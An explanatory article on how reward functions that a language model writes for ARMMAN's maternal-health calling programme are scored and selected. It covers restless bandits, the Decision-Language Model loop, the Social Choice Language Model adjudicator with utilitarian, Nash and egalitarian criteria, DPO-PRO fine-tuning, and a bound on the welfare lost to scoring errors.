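# Choosing among reward functions written by a language model: utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian criteria

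## Background: sharing out scarce help with a reward function

A reward function is a formula that assigns a value to each outcome a planning or learning system can bring about. The system searches for the course of action with the highest total value, so whoever writes the formula largely determines what the system does. Researchers now use large language models to write these formulas from requests in ordinary language, such as "prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers". One request can yield many formulas that are all plausible readings of it but send help to different people. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) draws on welfare economics to propose a method for choosing among them, called the Social Choice Language Model. The method scores every formula against each priority in the request, then uses a stated rule to combine the scores and select a formula. The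 paper tests it in simulations based partly on data from a maternal health programme in India.

### The calling programme

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs that programme, called mMitra. The free service began in 2013, according to ARMMAN's *mMITRA* page, and sends recorded health advice to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers, in a language and at a time they choose. The messages last a minute or two and match the stage of pregnancy or the age of the infant. ARMMAN now also uses mMitra as a testing ground for Kilkari, the Indian government's much larger messaging service. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women in mMitra live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months. To keep women listening, health workers phone some of them each week to encourage them, answer questions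 and sort out practical problems, but they have time for only a small fraction.

It matters which women the staff phone. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) divided 23,003 women into three groups and followed them for seven weeks. ARMMAN's staff phoned about 225 women a week in one group, chosen by a planning model, and the same number in a second group, chosen by simple rotation. The third group got no extra calls. Listening dropped off about 30% less in the model's group than in either of the others. Rotation was not significantly better than making no extra calls, but the evidence that the model did better than rotation was only suggestive (p = 0.098).

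ARMMAN put a system of this kind, SAHELI, into regular use in April 2022, and it had reached more than 350,000 mothers by the time the research project ended in summer 2025. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues report a later survey that measured behaviour rather than listening. Women who had received calls scored higher than comparable women who had not on whether they still took calcium after giving birth (0.306 against 0.244, p = 0.04). The gap for iron was similar but not statistically significant at the 5% level. A place on the weekly call list is therefore worth having, though the effects are modest and a woman who is not called still gets her recorded messages and can request a call herself.

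### The restless bandit and the Whittle index

The planning model is a restless multi-armed bandit. A "bandit" is a slot machine, an "arm" is one of its levers, and the player must decide which levers to pull. Here each woman is an arm and a phone call is a pull. The arms are "restless" because a woman's listening habits change from week to week whether or not anyone phones her.

Formally, the problem has N arms, a budget of K pulls per step and a horizon of T steps. In the simulations in *Balancing Act*, the arms are 2,100 women, the budget is 210 calls a week and the horizon is 12 weeks. Each woman is in one of two states, s = 1 (good) or s = 0 (bad). ARMMAN counts a woman as engaged, and so in the good state, if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week. Her chance of being engaged next week depends on her current state and on whether she gets a call, so four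 probabilities describe how she moves between states. Her utility is 1 for each week in the good state and 0 for each week in the bad state.

The simplest reward function copies that utility, with R(s) = s for everybody. It produces the default policy, which *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes as ARMMAN's old, fixed goal. The reward function counts everyone's good weeks equally, so the policy sends calls where they add the most good weeks. Women therefore don't all have the same chance of a call, and even this policy can heavily favour some groups.

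The best possible schedule is hard to compute. With two states per woman, 2,100 women have 2 to the power of 2,100 joint states. Glazebrook et al., in *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems*, cite a proof that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, a class for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. Most applications therefore use a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988.

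Whittle's idea is to look at one woman at a time and put a price on leaving her alone. Suppose the planner received a small payment, λ, for every week in which nobody phones her. If λ is tiny, phoning her is still the better choice; if it is large, the planner does better to take the payment. Her Whittle index is the payment at which the two choices are worth exactly the same:

W(s) = inf { λ : Q(s, 0, λ) = Q(s, 1, λ) }

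Here Q(s, a, λ) is the total discounted reward the planner can expect from a woman in state s after action a (1 for a call, 0 for no call), if every week without a call earns λ. The symbol "inf" means the smallest such payment. Glazebrook et al. note that λ can also be read as a charge for service, so that the index is the highest charge at which calling this woman is still worthwhile. Each week the planner computes every woman's index from her current state, and the health workers phone the K women with the highest indices.

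If the plan covers only one further week, a woman's index is the discount factor, times the amount a call would raise her chance of being engaged next week, times the reward for an engaged week. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the reward is 1. If a call would raise one hypothetical woman's chance from 0.3 to 0.5, her index is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18. If it would raise another's from 0.6 to 0.7, her index is 0.09. With only one call available, the first woman gets it, even though the second is more likely to be engaged. Over a longer horizon, the index also includes the lasting effects of a call, and a computer finds it by binary search.

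The method is a heuristic and is not guaranteed in general to find the best schedule. It also requires indexability, which means that as the payment rises, the set of states in which it is best not to phone must never shrink. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2020), in *Restless bandits*, attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity and strong results in practice.

### How features change who gets a call

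When women enrol, health workers record their age, education, income bracket and several other details. A global reward function is a single formula that takes details like these as inputs. Filling in one woman's details gives her personal reward function, which is used to compute her index.

For the formulas in this section the effect is easy to trace. If a woman's reward is w times s, where the weight w depends on her features, her Whittle index is w times what it would have been under the default reward, because every term in the calculation scales together. Doubling the weight of the second woman above raises her index from 0.09 to 0.18 and puts her level with the first. Doubling everybody's weight changes nothing. Only the ratios between weights matter, and they act on top of the difference that a call would make. (In the deployed system the features do a second job as well, since it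 also predicts from them how each woman will respond to a call.)

Those ratios can differ widely between formulas meant to express the same wish. For a request that favours older women, Behari and colleagues' human-specified target was 0.1s + 2s × oldest, where "oldest" is 1 for women in the top age group and 0 for the rest. An engaged week is then worth 2.1 for the oldest women and 0.1 for everyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One formula that a language model wrote for the request was s + 0.2s × oldest, which gives a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Both formulas favour the oldest women, but the second would redirect a call to them only where the choice was already close.

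A request with two parts leaves more room still. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues call each single goal in a request a preference clause, and a request with two or more of them a composite prompt. Most of their clauses ask for priority for some group, but a clause can also ask to leave the spread of utility over some feature unchanged, or to maximise total utility. Their own small example is the prompt "prioritise agents with A=0 and prioritise agents with B=1", where agents are the people who might get help and A and B are features with two values each. Let A=0 stand for low income and B=1 for older. Two formulas that fit the prompt are s(1−A)B and s(1−A) + sB. The value of one good week then depends on the type of person:

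| Type of person | Default: s | s(1−A)B | s(1−A) + sB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=0, B=1 (low income, older) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A=0, B=0 (low income, younger) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A=1, B=1 (higher income, older) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A=1, B=0 (higher income, younger) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The word "and" can reasonably be read in two ways. Under the product formula, it means the overlap of the two groups, so only women who are both poor and older have a claim, and a poor young woman has no more claim than a rich young one. Under the sum, a woman who is either poor or older has a claim, and a woman who is both has twice the claim.

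Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four women, one from each row, have default indices of 0.05, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.20, and that there is a single call to make. Under the default reward, the call goes to the higher-income younger woman, whose index is 0.20. Under the product formula, only the low-income older woman has an index above zero, so she gets the call. Under the sum, the indices become 0.10, 0.18, 0.12 and 0, and the call goes to the low-income younger woman. The low-income older woman comes third under the sum, even though she belongs to both priority groups, because a call would help her so little that even a double weight does not make up for it.

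### Two clauses, one budget

Adding a clause to a request does not increase the number of calls. If the two groups do not overlap, each call can go to a member of at most one of them. Overlap reduces the conflict, since a call to a low-income older woman serves both clauses. The planner can also take calls from people outside both groups before taking any from either group. Once these options run out, more calls for one group mean fewer for the other. A composite prompt therefore sets two objectives, and usually no single formula is best for both.

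A plot makes this easier to see. Let the horizontal axis show how much the utility of low-income women changes compared with the default policy, and the vertical axis the same for older women. Each candidate reward function becomes a point. Imagine five of them:

- F: low-income women gain 20%, older women gain 2%
- G: 12% and 11%
- H: 3% and 17%
- J: 10% and 8%
- L: low-income women gain 15%, older women lose 4%

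One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every clause and better on at least one. On the plot, the dominating point lies above the other, to its right, or both. G dominates J, and F dominates L, so anyone who cares only about these two clauses has no reason to pick J or L. The remaining three form the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. They run from F at the lower right to H at the upper left, and moving from one to another always leaves one of the groups worse off.

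Verma and colleagues plot the functions that a language model wrote and mark those that no other function in the pool dominates, so the frontier depends on what is in the pool. A better formula than G may exist that the model never wrote, and no rule for choosing from the pool can select it.

### Social welfare functions

Choosing among F, G and H requires deciding whose interests count for more, which ruling out J and L did not. A social welfare function, as used here, is a formula that combines a candidate's scores on all the clauses into one number, so that we can rank the candidates and choose the highest. The number might be the sum of the scores, their product, or the lowest of them. If it rises whenever any one score rises, the winner always lies on the frontier, and the formula determines where. The term comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many voters' preferences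 into one decision. Here the candidates are reward functions, and the voters are the clauses of the request rather than the mothers.

Economists also use "social welfare function" in a different sense, due to Kenneth Arrow, for a rule that combines voters' rankings of the options, without scores, into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such rule can meet all of four modest-looking conditions: it works for any set of rankings, it ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, its ordering of two options depends only on how the voters order those two, and no single voter always gets their way.

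A ranking leaves out the size of the gains, as the five-point example shows. The low-income clause ranks the frontier F, G, H and the older-women clause ranks it H, G, F. If G offered gains of 4% and 3% instead of 12% and 11%, both rankings would stay the same, but G would be a poor compromise instead of a good one. A rule that uses scores can distinguish these two cases, and Arrow's theorem does not apply to it because it uses more information than the rules the theorem covers. However, such a rule requires the scores to be meaningful as amounts. Adding G's 12% to its 11%, or calling the 11% the lower of the two, assumes that a percentage point measures the same thing for low-income women as it does for older women.

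## Letting the language model choose among its own reward functions

In 2023 Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward functions as code, mostly for robots. Eureka trains a controller in simulation on each candidate reward function, then ranks the candidates by a fitness score that directly measures success at the task, such as how often a simulated hand manages to turn an object. Because a person has defined success in advance, the language model only has to find a reward function that leads to it.

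Nobody has such a score for "prioritise low-income mothers". To write one, a health planner would have to decide how many good weeks among other women to give up for one more good week among low-income women. A planner who had decided that could more or less write the reward function without help. Behari and colleagues therefore built their Decision-Language Model (DLM) to work without a fitness score. They assume a correct way of scoring policies exists in principle, but they use it only to grade the finished result. During the search, the language model reads a summary of simulated outcomes and picks the candidate that seems to fit the request best.

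### The DLM loop

1. A user writes a request. The system adds a list of the features recorded for each woman, an explanation of the two states, and an instruction to write one line of Python whose value rises with the state.
2. The language model writes K candidate reward functions. In the main experiment K was 2.
3. For each candidate, the system trains a policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that here takes the place of the Whittle index.
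4. The system runs each trained policy and counts the good states. For every age band, income bracket, education level and so on, it works out what percentage of all the good states went to women in that group.
5. The language model receives the request, the candidate formulas and these percentages, and replies with the number of the best candidate.
6. The system adds the chosen formula to the prompt as an example of a good earlier attempt and returns to step 2. After the last round, it outputs that round's choice. The main experiment had two rounds.

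In one run that Behari and colleagues print in full, the request was to "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution". The first candidate, 3s + 4s × (aged 31 or over), gave the oldest band 28.17% of all good states. The second, 0.1s + 2s × (aged 41 or over), gave that band 31.65%. The model picked the second, which is sensible if the aim is to help the oldest women.

The percentages have two problems, however. A group's share can rise because other women lost good weeks, even if the group gained none. The summary also covers only one feature at a time. For a request to favour middle-aged Marathi speakers, one candidate gave 83.14% of good states to Marathi speakers and 82.79% to women aged 31 to 40. The other gave 81.74% and 81.90%. The model picked the first, but the summary had no figure for women in both groups, whom the request was about. A later version of the loop by Verma and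 colleagues lists each group's total utility instead of its share, which fixes the first problem but not the second.

### How close the model came to a human's formula

Behari and colleagues tested DLM on 16 requests, with Google's Gemini Pro as the language model. They built the simulation from seven weeks of records on 7,668 women in ARMMAN's programme and drew 48 of them for each run, with 200 runs per request. For every request they also wrote a target reward function by hand, which the language model never saw. The score for a policy was

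(R − R_random) / (R_target − R_random)

where R is the reward that the policy collects when the target formula does the counting. A score of 0 means no better than calling women at random, and 1 means as good as a policy trained on the target itself.

The default policy averaged 0.57. DLM without the choosing and reseeding steps averaged 0.87, and the full loop averaged 0.93 (a table in the appendix lists these two averages as 0.85 and 0.92). The full loop beat the default policy on all 16 requests and significantly improved on the model's first attempts in eight. Its largest gain was on a request to favour women who prefer evening calls and had registered through an NGO, where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.90. On a request to favour both the youngest and the oldest women, the first attempts matched the target with a score of 1.00, and further rounds lowered it to 0.92. Asking the model to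 reason step by step did not significantly improve the results.

These are good results for a system whose only human input is a sentence, but they depend heavily on the targets. Every request asked for a slight preference, yet every target used the same 21-to-1 ratio as the target for older women. A person who took "slightly" literally would have written quite different targets.

A formula can also score highly while using few of the target's features. For the request to favour women who do not own their own phone, the full loop's formulas scored 0.97, even though on average only 11% of their features were ones the target used, and they included only 17% of the target's features. Discussing another request with a similar mismatch, Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may find substitute features that are correlated with the intended ones. A formula that relies on such substitutes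 could fail in a population where the correlation is different.

Scoring each composite prompt against a single target is an important limitation. When a request named two characteristics, Behari and colleagues decided in advance whether the target should favour women with both or women with either. Because the target combines the two priorities, the score measures agreement with one reading of the request and can't show how the benefit was divided between them.

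The same assumption appears in their theoretical argument. They treat a reward function as a weighted sum of features and assume that there is a correct set of weights, w*, and that the model's assessment of the outcomes never gets worse if no weight moves further from w*. They then prove that some transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can find the best weights on a coarse grid. It raises one weight at a time by a fixed factor (Gemini often used 10) until its assessment stops improving, then moves on to the next. This doesn't show that Gemini works this way. The proof also takes w* as given, but two planners who agree that poor women and older women should both have priority may still want different weights, because the weights set the trade-off between the groups.

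### Lopsided and dominated picks

Verma and colleagues ran their version of DLM, which uses a Whittle index planner instead of reinforcement learning, on composite prompts. The language model wrote four candidate reward functions in each of five rounds, for a pool of 20. They plotted the pools for two prompts, with one axis for each group.

When asked to prioritise older agents and agents with low education, the model picked a formula on the Pareto frontier that clearly favoured one of the groups. When asked to prioritise older agents and agents with low income, it picked a formula that was dominated by another in the pool. Verma and colleagues say that such dominated picks may even harm one group while strongly benefiting the other. They report that the model's picks came from very different parts of the frontier and that in "many other instances" the picks were not on it, but they don't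 give a count.

The two faults call for different responses. In the five-point example from the previous section, a lopsided pick is like choosing F, which gives low-income women a gain of 20% and older women 2%. A planner might want that, but the user asked for both priorities without ranking them and can't know beforehand whether the model will return something like F, G or H. A dominated pick is like choosing L when F would give both groups more, which is a mistake however the user wants to balance them.

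It is harder to say why the model makes dominated picks, and Verma and colleagues don't separate the possible causes. One is that the model compares only the candidates from one round at a time and the system returns the last round's choice, so a better formula from an earlier round may already have been dropped. Another is that "old" is vague. Verma and colleagues took it to mean the highest age band, but a model that took it to mean the top two bands could pick a formula that is dominated on their plot but reasonable under that definition.

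The selection prompt may contribute as well. It lists each candidate's outcomes but not those of the default policy, so the numbers don't show whether a group has lost ground compared with the present arrangement. They do show which candidate is better for a given group, and when the goal has one clause that may be enough. In one of the prompts that Verma and colleagues print, the goal is to favour highly educated women. One candidate is a negative sum of education features that doesn't contain the state s, so a call can never raise the reward, every woman's index is zero, and the calls aren't directed at any particular group. The other candidate is s × graduate. Utility among graduates was 21.13 under the first and 29.36 under the second, and among postgraduates 60.89 and 65.93. The model picked the second. When the goal has two clauses, the figures for one group often rise as those for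 the other fall, and identifying the best candidate then requires some view of how to weigh the groups. Verma and colleagues tried adding worked examples to the selection prompt, but this made little difference on the data based on ARMMAN's programme.

### Which trade-off does a model make by default?

A language model that picks among F, G and H makes a trade-off even if no one has stated it. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-offs that 20 language models make in a simulated job market. One model, the allocator, assigns question-answering and mathematics tasks one at a time to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. The tasks represent work opportunities, so a recipient with more tasks counts as better off. A correct answer earns 1, and every answer has a cost proportional to its length.

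Efficiency in this game is the total reward divided by the total cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, calculated from the number of tasks each recipient has received. It equals 1 when everyone has received the same number and falls towards 0 as one recipient gets everything. Shi and colleagues built 63 sequences of 50 tasks and grouped the tasks so that the same recipients tended to do best throughout a sequence. A run lasts about 100 rounds, including repeat attempts at failed tasks. After each round the allocator sees the current efficiency and fairness. They also ran several simple rules for comparison, and three of these appear below beside six of the models.

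| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: recipient with fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: random recipient | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Grok-4 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Rule: recipients with highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 |

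All 20 models spread the work less evenly than random assignment did. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of them have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they favour collective output over an equal spread of work. The figures only partly support this, because an allocator aiming only for output could have followed the highest-returns rule, and no model reached even 60% of that rule's efficiency. Grok-4 did worse on both measures than the rule that gives each task to whoever has had the fewest, and GPT-5 did worse on both than four of the other models in the table. These outcomes are dominated, like some of the picks in DLM, and no welfare function that rewards both fairness and efficiency would rank them highest.

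The word "utilitarian" also has a different meaning here from the one it has for reward functions, where the utilitarian criterion adds up the scores on all the clauses. If welfare in the game is the number of tasks a recipient gets, adding up welfare gives no reason to favour the strongest recipients. (Weak recipients fail more often, and the repeat attempts only increase the number of tasks handed out.)

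Some of the inequality seems to come from poor judgement rather than any view about fairness. At the start, the allocator sees a public rating of each recipient's general ability. Shi and colleagues found that the models ranked highest as chatbots tended to keep relying on the recipients' initial ratings, and gave much of the work to recipients with good reputations and middling results. The models that did best in the game paid more attention to actual returns.

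Small changes to the instructions shifted the balance between fairness and efficiency. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning before each decision, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models: promising a reward for equal distribution, threatening a penalty for inequality, citing evidence and social norms, and presenting fairness as a value in itself. Promises and threats each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, but lowered efficiency by 7.28 and 6.26 points respectively. The other two raised fairness by 0.03 and 0.02. The effects varied widely between models. A threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23 and lowered its efficiency by 17.92 points, while a promised reward made DeepSeek-V3.1 less fair.

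The allocators in this study date from 2025, and newer models have replaced many of them, so the ranking is of limited use. They also chose a recipient for each task, which differs from choosing a formula once. Still, the study gives little reason to expect a language model to apply a consistent welfare function when nobody supplies one. The trade-off varied between models and, within a model, with the length of the answer and the tone of the prompt. A health worker who rewords a request could unintentionally change the balance between two groups of women.

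### Training the model to write better rewards

Another response is to train the language model to write good reward functions in the first place. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, argue that this suits non-profits better than DLM. Running simulations for every request is expensive. Organisations with sensitive data may also have to use small open models on their own machines, and DLM's loop needs a capable model to choose the reward function.

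The method starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune language models. Each training example contains a prompt, two possible answers and a label for the better one. Here the answers are two candidate reward functions for a restless bandit, and a language model supplies the label. DPO makes the model being fine-tuned more likely to produce the preferred answer than it was at the start, and less likely to produce the other.

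The labels are unreliable for this task. To judge a reward function properly, the annotator has to work out which women would get calls under it and what would happen to them, and requests such as "prioritize older individuals" are vague to begin with. Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, therefore uses an estimate q of the probability that the first answer is better, and trains the model against the least favourable probability p within a set distance of q:

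(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

ρ sets how much error in the labels the method allows for. Since p is a single number, the worst case has a simple solution. If the model currently favours the first answer, the method lowers q by √(ρq(1 − q)), stopping at 0, and if the model favours the second, it raises q by the same amount, stopping at 1.

When ρ = 0.1 and the model leans towards the first answer, a confident label of q = 0.95 becomes about 0.88, which still strongly supports that answer. A weak label of q = 0.6 becomes about 0.45, which slightly favours the second. The model can therefore learn a firm preference only where the label is firm. Kim and colleagues show that this amounts to ordinary DPO plus a penalty for confidence, which is heavier where the label is ambiguous. Earlier robust versions of DPO also guarded against unlikely prompts and answers, which Kim and colleagues consider needlessly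 cautious. Their version adds almost no computation to training.

They tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a general benchmark for preference training, and on a simulation of ARMMAN's calling programme. They report that noisy labels affected it less than ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions in both tests. On the calling task, it performed about as well as DLM with much less computation per request. This is useful for an organisation that lacks the computing resources to run simulations for every request, but for composite prompts, matching DLM is weak evidence of quality, given the choices that Verma and colleagues observed.

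DPO-PRO also doesn't settle how to balance the clauses of a request. One of Kim and colleagues' examples asks for a focus on both young mothers and people with low income, and each pair of reward functions for it gets one overall label. F produces gains of 20% and 2% for the two groups, while H produces gains of 3% and 17%. An annotator who adds up the gains prefers F, by 22 to 20, and one who looks at the group that gains less prefers H, by 3 to 2. If annotators divide evenly between these approaches, q is 0.5, and DPO-PRO treats the pair as ambiguous and discourages the model from preferring either. That is a reasonable response when annotators have misjudged the outcomes, but these annotators agree about the outcomes and disagree about what is fair, so more careful labelling would not resolve their disagreement.

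If the annotators all added up the gains instead, their labels would be consistent and the model would learn to write formulas like F. The trade-off would then be encoded in the model's weights, where a health worker couldn't read it or change it for a single request. Changing the trade-off would require new labels and more training. Fine-tuning can still improve the set of candidates, and a separate component with a stated rule could then choose among them.

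## How the adjudicator scores and selects a reward function

In the Social Choice Language Model (SCLM), a generator run by a language model writes the reward functions, and a separate component, the adjudicator, selects one. Verma and colleagues treat the selection as an election, with the clauses of the request as voters and the reward functions as candidates. The adjudicator scores each reward function on each clause, then selects the winner using a social welfare function picked by the user.

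Each score covers only one concern. The score for "prioritise low-income mothers" does not account for older mothers, so a formula that sends nearly every call to low-income women can score very well on it. The welfare function balances the groups afterwards. DLM asked the language model, in one answer, both to judge how much each formula helps each group and to decide how much each group's gain should count. Under SCLM, a person decides how the gains should count by choosing a written rule.

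The scheme depends on someone first splitting the request into clauses. Verma and colleagues define a request as a set of clauses, and they built their composite test prompts by joining two existing prompts. Real requests can be harder to split. "Help poor mothers, especially the older ones" could be a single clause about women who are both poor and older. If the system splits it in two, older women who aren't poor also count as a priority for calls, which the speaker may not have intended.

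### One run from request to winner

One example request is "prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers". Verma and colleagues' version of the DLM loop generates four candidate reward functions in each of five rounds. Its prompt lists 19 yes-or-no features (five age bands, seven levels of education and seven income brackets) and asks for a formula that is always positive and rises with the state.

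The planner simulates each candidate's calls ten times, and after each round the language model picks one candidate to guide the next round. The final pool holds 20 candidates. On a computer with an M1 chip and 16 GB of memory, Verma and colleagues needed about three hours to generate 360 candidates, or ten minutes per request. Limits on queries to Gemini Pro caused most of the delay.

DLM would now return the last round's pick, but SCLM keeps all 20 formulas, so the adjudicator can still select a good one from the first round. The language model's picks still matter because each one influences the next round. If the model keeps picking formulas that strongly favour low-income women, later candidates may resemble them, and the adjudicator may have few balanced formulas to choose from.

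The adjudicator then fills in a table with one row per candidate and one column per clause. A full table would have 20 rows. Suppose five of them are the formulas from the earlier example, and the scores are the percentage gains for each group.

| Candidate | Low-income clause | Older clause | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| G | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| H | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| J | 10 | 8 | 18 |
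| L | 15 | −4 | 11 |

If the user has picked the utilitarian criterion, the adjudicator compares the sums and returns G. Under the Nash criterion it compares the products of the two scores, and under the egalitarian criterion it compares each function's lower score. With these numbers, it returns G in both cases too. This last step is arithmetic, so anyone with the table can check it by hand, and the same table and rule always give the same winner unless there is a tie. Filling in the table is harder, and Verma and colleagues offer two methods for doing it.

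### Scoring by simulation

The simulator scorer first gets a separate reward function for each clause. It reruns the whole DLM loop with "prioritise low-income mothers" as the only request and keeps the formula that the language model selects, then does the same for "prioritise older mothers". These formulas are yardsticks, so they aren't candidates in the election and don't affect who gets a call during scoring.

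The scorer then takes a candidate from the pool, simulates the calls that this candidate would produce, and uses the yardstick to count what the outcome is worth. Yardsticks can be on very different scales, so it converts the result into a change relative to the default policy:

score = (reward under the candidate − reward under the default) / reward under the default

The yardstick determines which weeks count in all three places. Suppose low-income women have 500 good weeks under the default policy and 600 under candidate F, while everyone else has 500 under the default and 450 under F. If the yardstick is s × low-income, only the good weeks of low-income women count, so the reward rises from 500 to 600 and F scores 20%.

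The result depends on how the language model wrote the yardstick. A yardstick in the same form as the earlier s + 0.2s × oldest would be s + 0.2s × low-income, which values a good week at 1.2 for low-income women and 1 for everyone else. The default policy then earns 1.2 × 500 + 500 = 1,100 and F earns 1.2 × 600 + 450 = 1,170, so F scores only 6.4%. F has done as much for low-income women as before, but the score now also reflects the losses among other women. Dividing by the default removes the effect of multiplying a whole yardstick by ten, but not the effect of including other women's good weeks. The low-income clause would therefore count for less in a sum of scores, although nobody decided that it should.

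The best evidence of how good yardsticks written in this way are likely to be comes from Behari and colleagues, whose version of the loop reached at least 90% of the target's performance on 11 of 16 requests. Those figures measure the calls that a formula leads to, whereas a yardstick has to count the right women, which is a stricter test. For the plain request to favour older women, the target used only the top age band, and about one in six of the full loop's formulas left that feature out. For a vaguer request about women who find technology difficult, the target favoured anyone who used a husband's or a family phone. One formula from the loop favoured only women who used a husband's phone and had registered through certain organisations. As a yardstick, it would give no extra credit for helping a woman with a family phone. Verma and colleagues run more rounds with more candidates in each,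 which may produce better formulas.

A yardstick could be far off. In an example from Verma and colleagues, the request is to focus on young mothers, and the model answers with the state multiplied by feature 7, which the prompt lists as schooling to between the sixth and ninth grade. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, a yardstick of this kind would reward calls to women with that level of schooling, whatever their age. A yardstick that leaves out the state would give every policy the same total, so every candidate would score zero and the clause would not affect the selection.

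Errors of this sort don't shrink with more simulation runs. Some are hard to see in the scores because the same language model writes both the candidates and the yardsticks. If the model takes "older" to mean over 30 when the health planner means over 40, candidates that favour women in their thirties will score well on a yardstick that contains the same misreading. A person can catch the problem by reading the yardstick, which is one line of code.

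### Scoring by rating

The other scorer uses the language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each candidate's formula fits each clause. The prompt for each pair contains the candidate's code, the clause, and the total utility in each age band, education level and income bracket under that candidate's policy. Verma and colleagues print many of their prompts but not this one, so the meaning of a 3, for example, isn't documented.

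The paper proposes scoring with a language model for cases where the loop can't produce a good yardstick, and because simulation can be slow. This method is more flexible, since the model can rate a formula against a clause that is itself hard to express as a formula. The model's task is also easier than in DLM, because it considers one clause at a time and doesn't have to weigh low-income women against older women.

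Both scorers rely on simulation, because the totals in the rating prompt come from simulating the candidate's policy, which the generator has already done. The rating scorer therefore saves only the work of making yardsticks. For a request with two clauses, that work takes 50 calls to the language model (for each clause, 20 to write formulas and five to choose among them) and 40 more policies to simulate. At the pace of the experiments, that is about 20 minutes. Rating 20 candidates on two clauses takes 40 calls. A system can reuse a yardstick when the same clause appears in another request for the same group of women, as each clause did in four of the 12 composite prompts that Verma and colleagues tested. Ratings apply only to one pool, so an organisation that keeps combining the same few priorities could make fewer language-model calls with yardsticks.

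The rating scorer also has less information than the simulator scorer and passes less of it on. Its prompt, like DLM's summary of outcomes, has no figure for women who are both poor and older. The simulator scorer can count these women because it applies a yardstick to each woman individually. Ratings are also too coarse to register some differences between candidates. G, with gains of 12% and 11%, and J, with gains of 10% and 8%, might both receive ratings of 4 and 4, although G is better for both groups. The adjudicator would then have a tie and could return J. Ties are especially likely under the egalitarian criterion, because it compares the 20 candidates by their lowest ratings, which can take only five values.

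A rating may also depend on how the prompt is worded. The evidence for this is indirect, because Shi and colleagues found sensitivity to wording in models that shared out work, not in models that rated formulas. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the simulator scorer led to better selections than the rating scorer, which they attribute to the extra information from simulation.

### How much a scoring error can cost

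Both scorers make mistakes, but Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much welfare those mistakes can lose. Suppose that, for every candidate and clause, the reported score is at least α times the true score and at most the true score divided by α, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, a true score of 10 can be reported as anything from 9 to about 11.1. Under this assumption, the candidate the adjudicator selects loses at most a fraction 1 − α² of the welfare of the best candidate in the pool.

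Each of the three criteria can be written as an average of a candidate's scores. For the Nash criterion with two clauses, this average is the square root of the product, which picks the same winner as the product. The proof uses two properties that these averages share. Raising a score never lowers the average, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number multiplies the average by that number.

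B is the truly best candidate and C is the selected one. W is the average of a candidate's true scores, and V is the average of its reported scores.

1. For every candidate, V is at least αW and at most W/α. This follows from the two properties, because each reported score lies between α times the true score and 1/α times the true score.
2. The adjudicator selected C because its reported average was the highest, so V(C) ≥ V(B).
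3. Since V(C) is at most W(C)/α, it follows that W(C) ≥ αV(C).
4. Since V(B) is at least αW(B), it follows that αV(B) ≥ α²W(B).

Combining these inequalities gives W(C) ≥ αV(C) ≥ αV(B) ≥ α²W(B). The selected candidate therefore has at least α² times the best available welfare. The factor α appears twice because the score can be too low for the best candidate and too high for another at the same time.

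| α | Range in which a true score of 10 can appear | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 to 11.1 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 7.0 to 14.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 to 20.0 | 75% |

No smaller limit would hold in general. Let α be 0.9, and suppose one candidate deserves 10 on both clauses and another deserves 8.1 on both. If the scorer understates the better candidate and overstates the worse one as much as α allows, it gives both candidates 9 on each clause. They tie, and a tie-break that picks the worse one loses 19% under any of the three criteria.

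Verma and colleagues say that the loss "degrades gracefully" as the error grows. That is fair for small errors, since the loss is at most 4% when α is 0.98, but it is less reassuring for ratings from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 where 2 was correct makes α 0.5, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 75%. The same one-point error with a rating of 4 where 5 was correct makes α 0.8, which allows a loss of up to 36%. The worst entry in the table sets α for the whole pool, so one bad rating among 40 is enough to weaken the guarantee.

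Actual losses will often be much smaller than the bound. If the scorer overstates every score by 10%, the order of the candidates doesn't change and nothing is lost. An error on a candidate that would not have been selected anyway may also do no harm. But nobody can work out α for a particular request without knowing the true scores, so a health planner can't use the bound to judge how far to trust a given selection.

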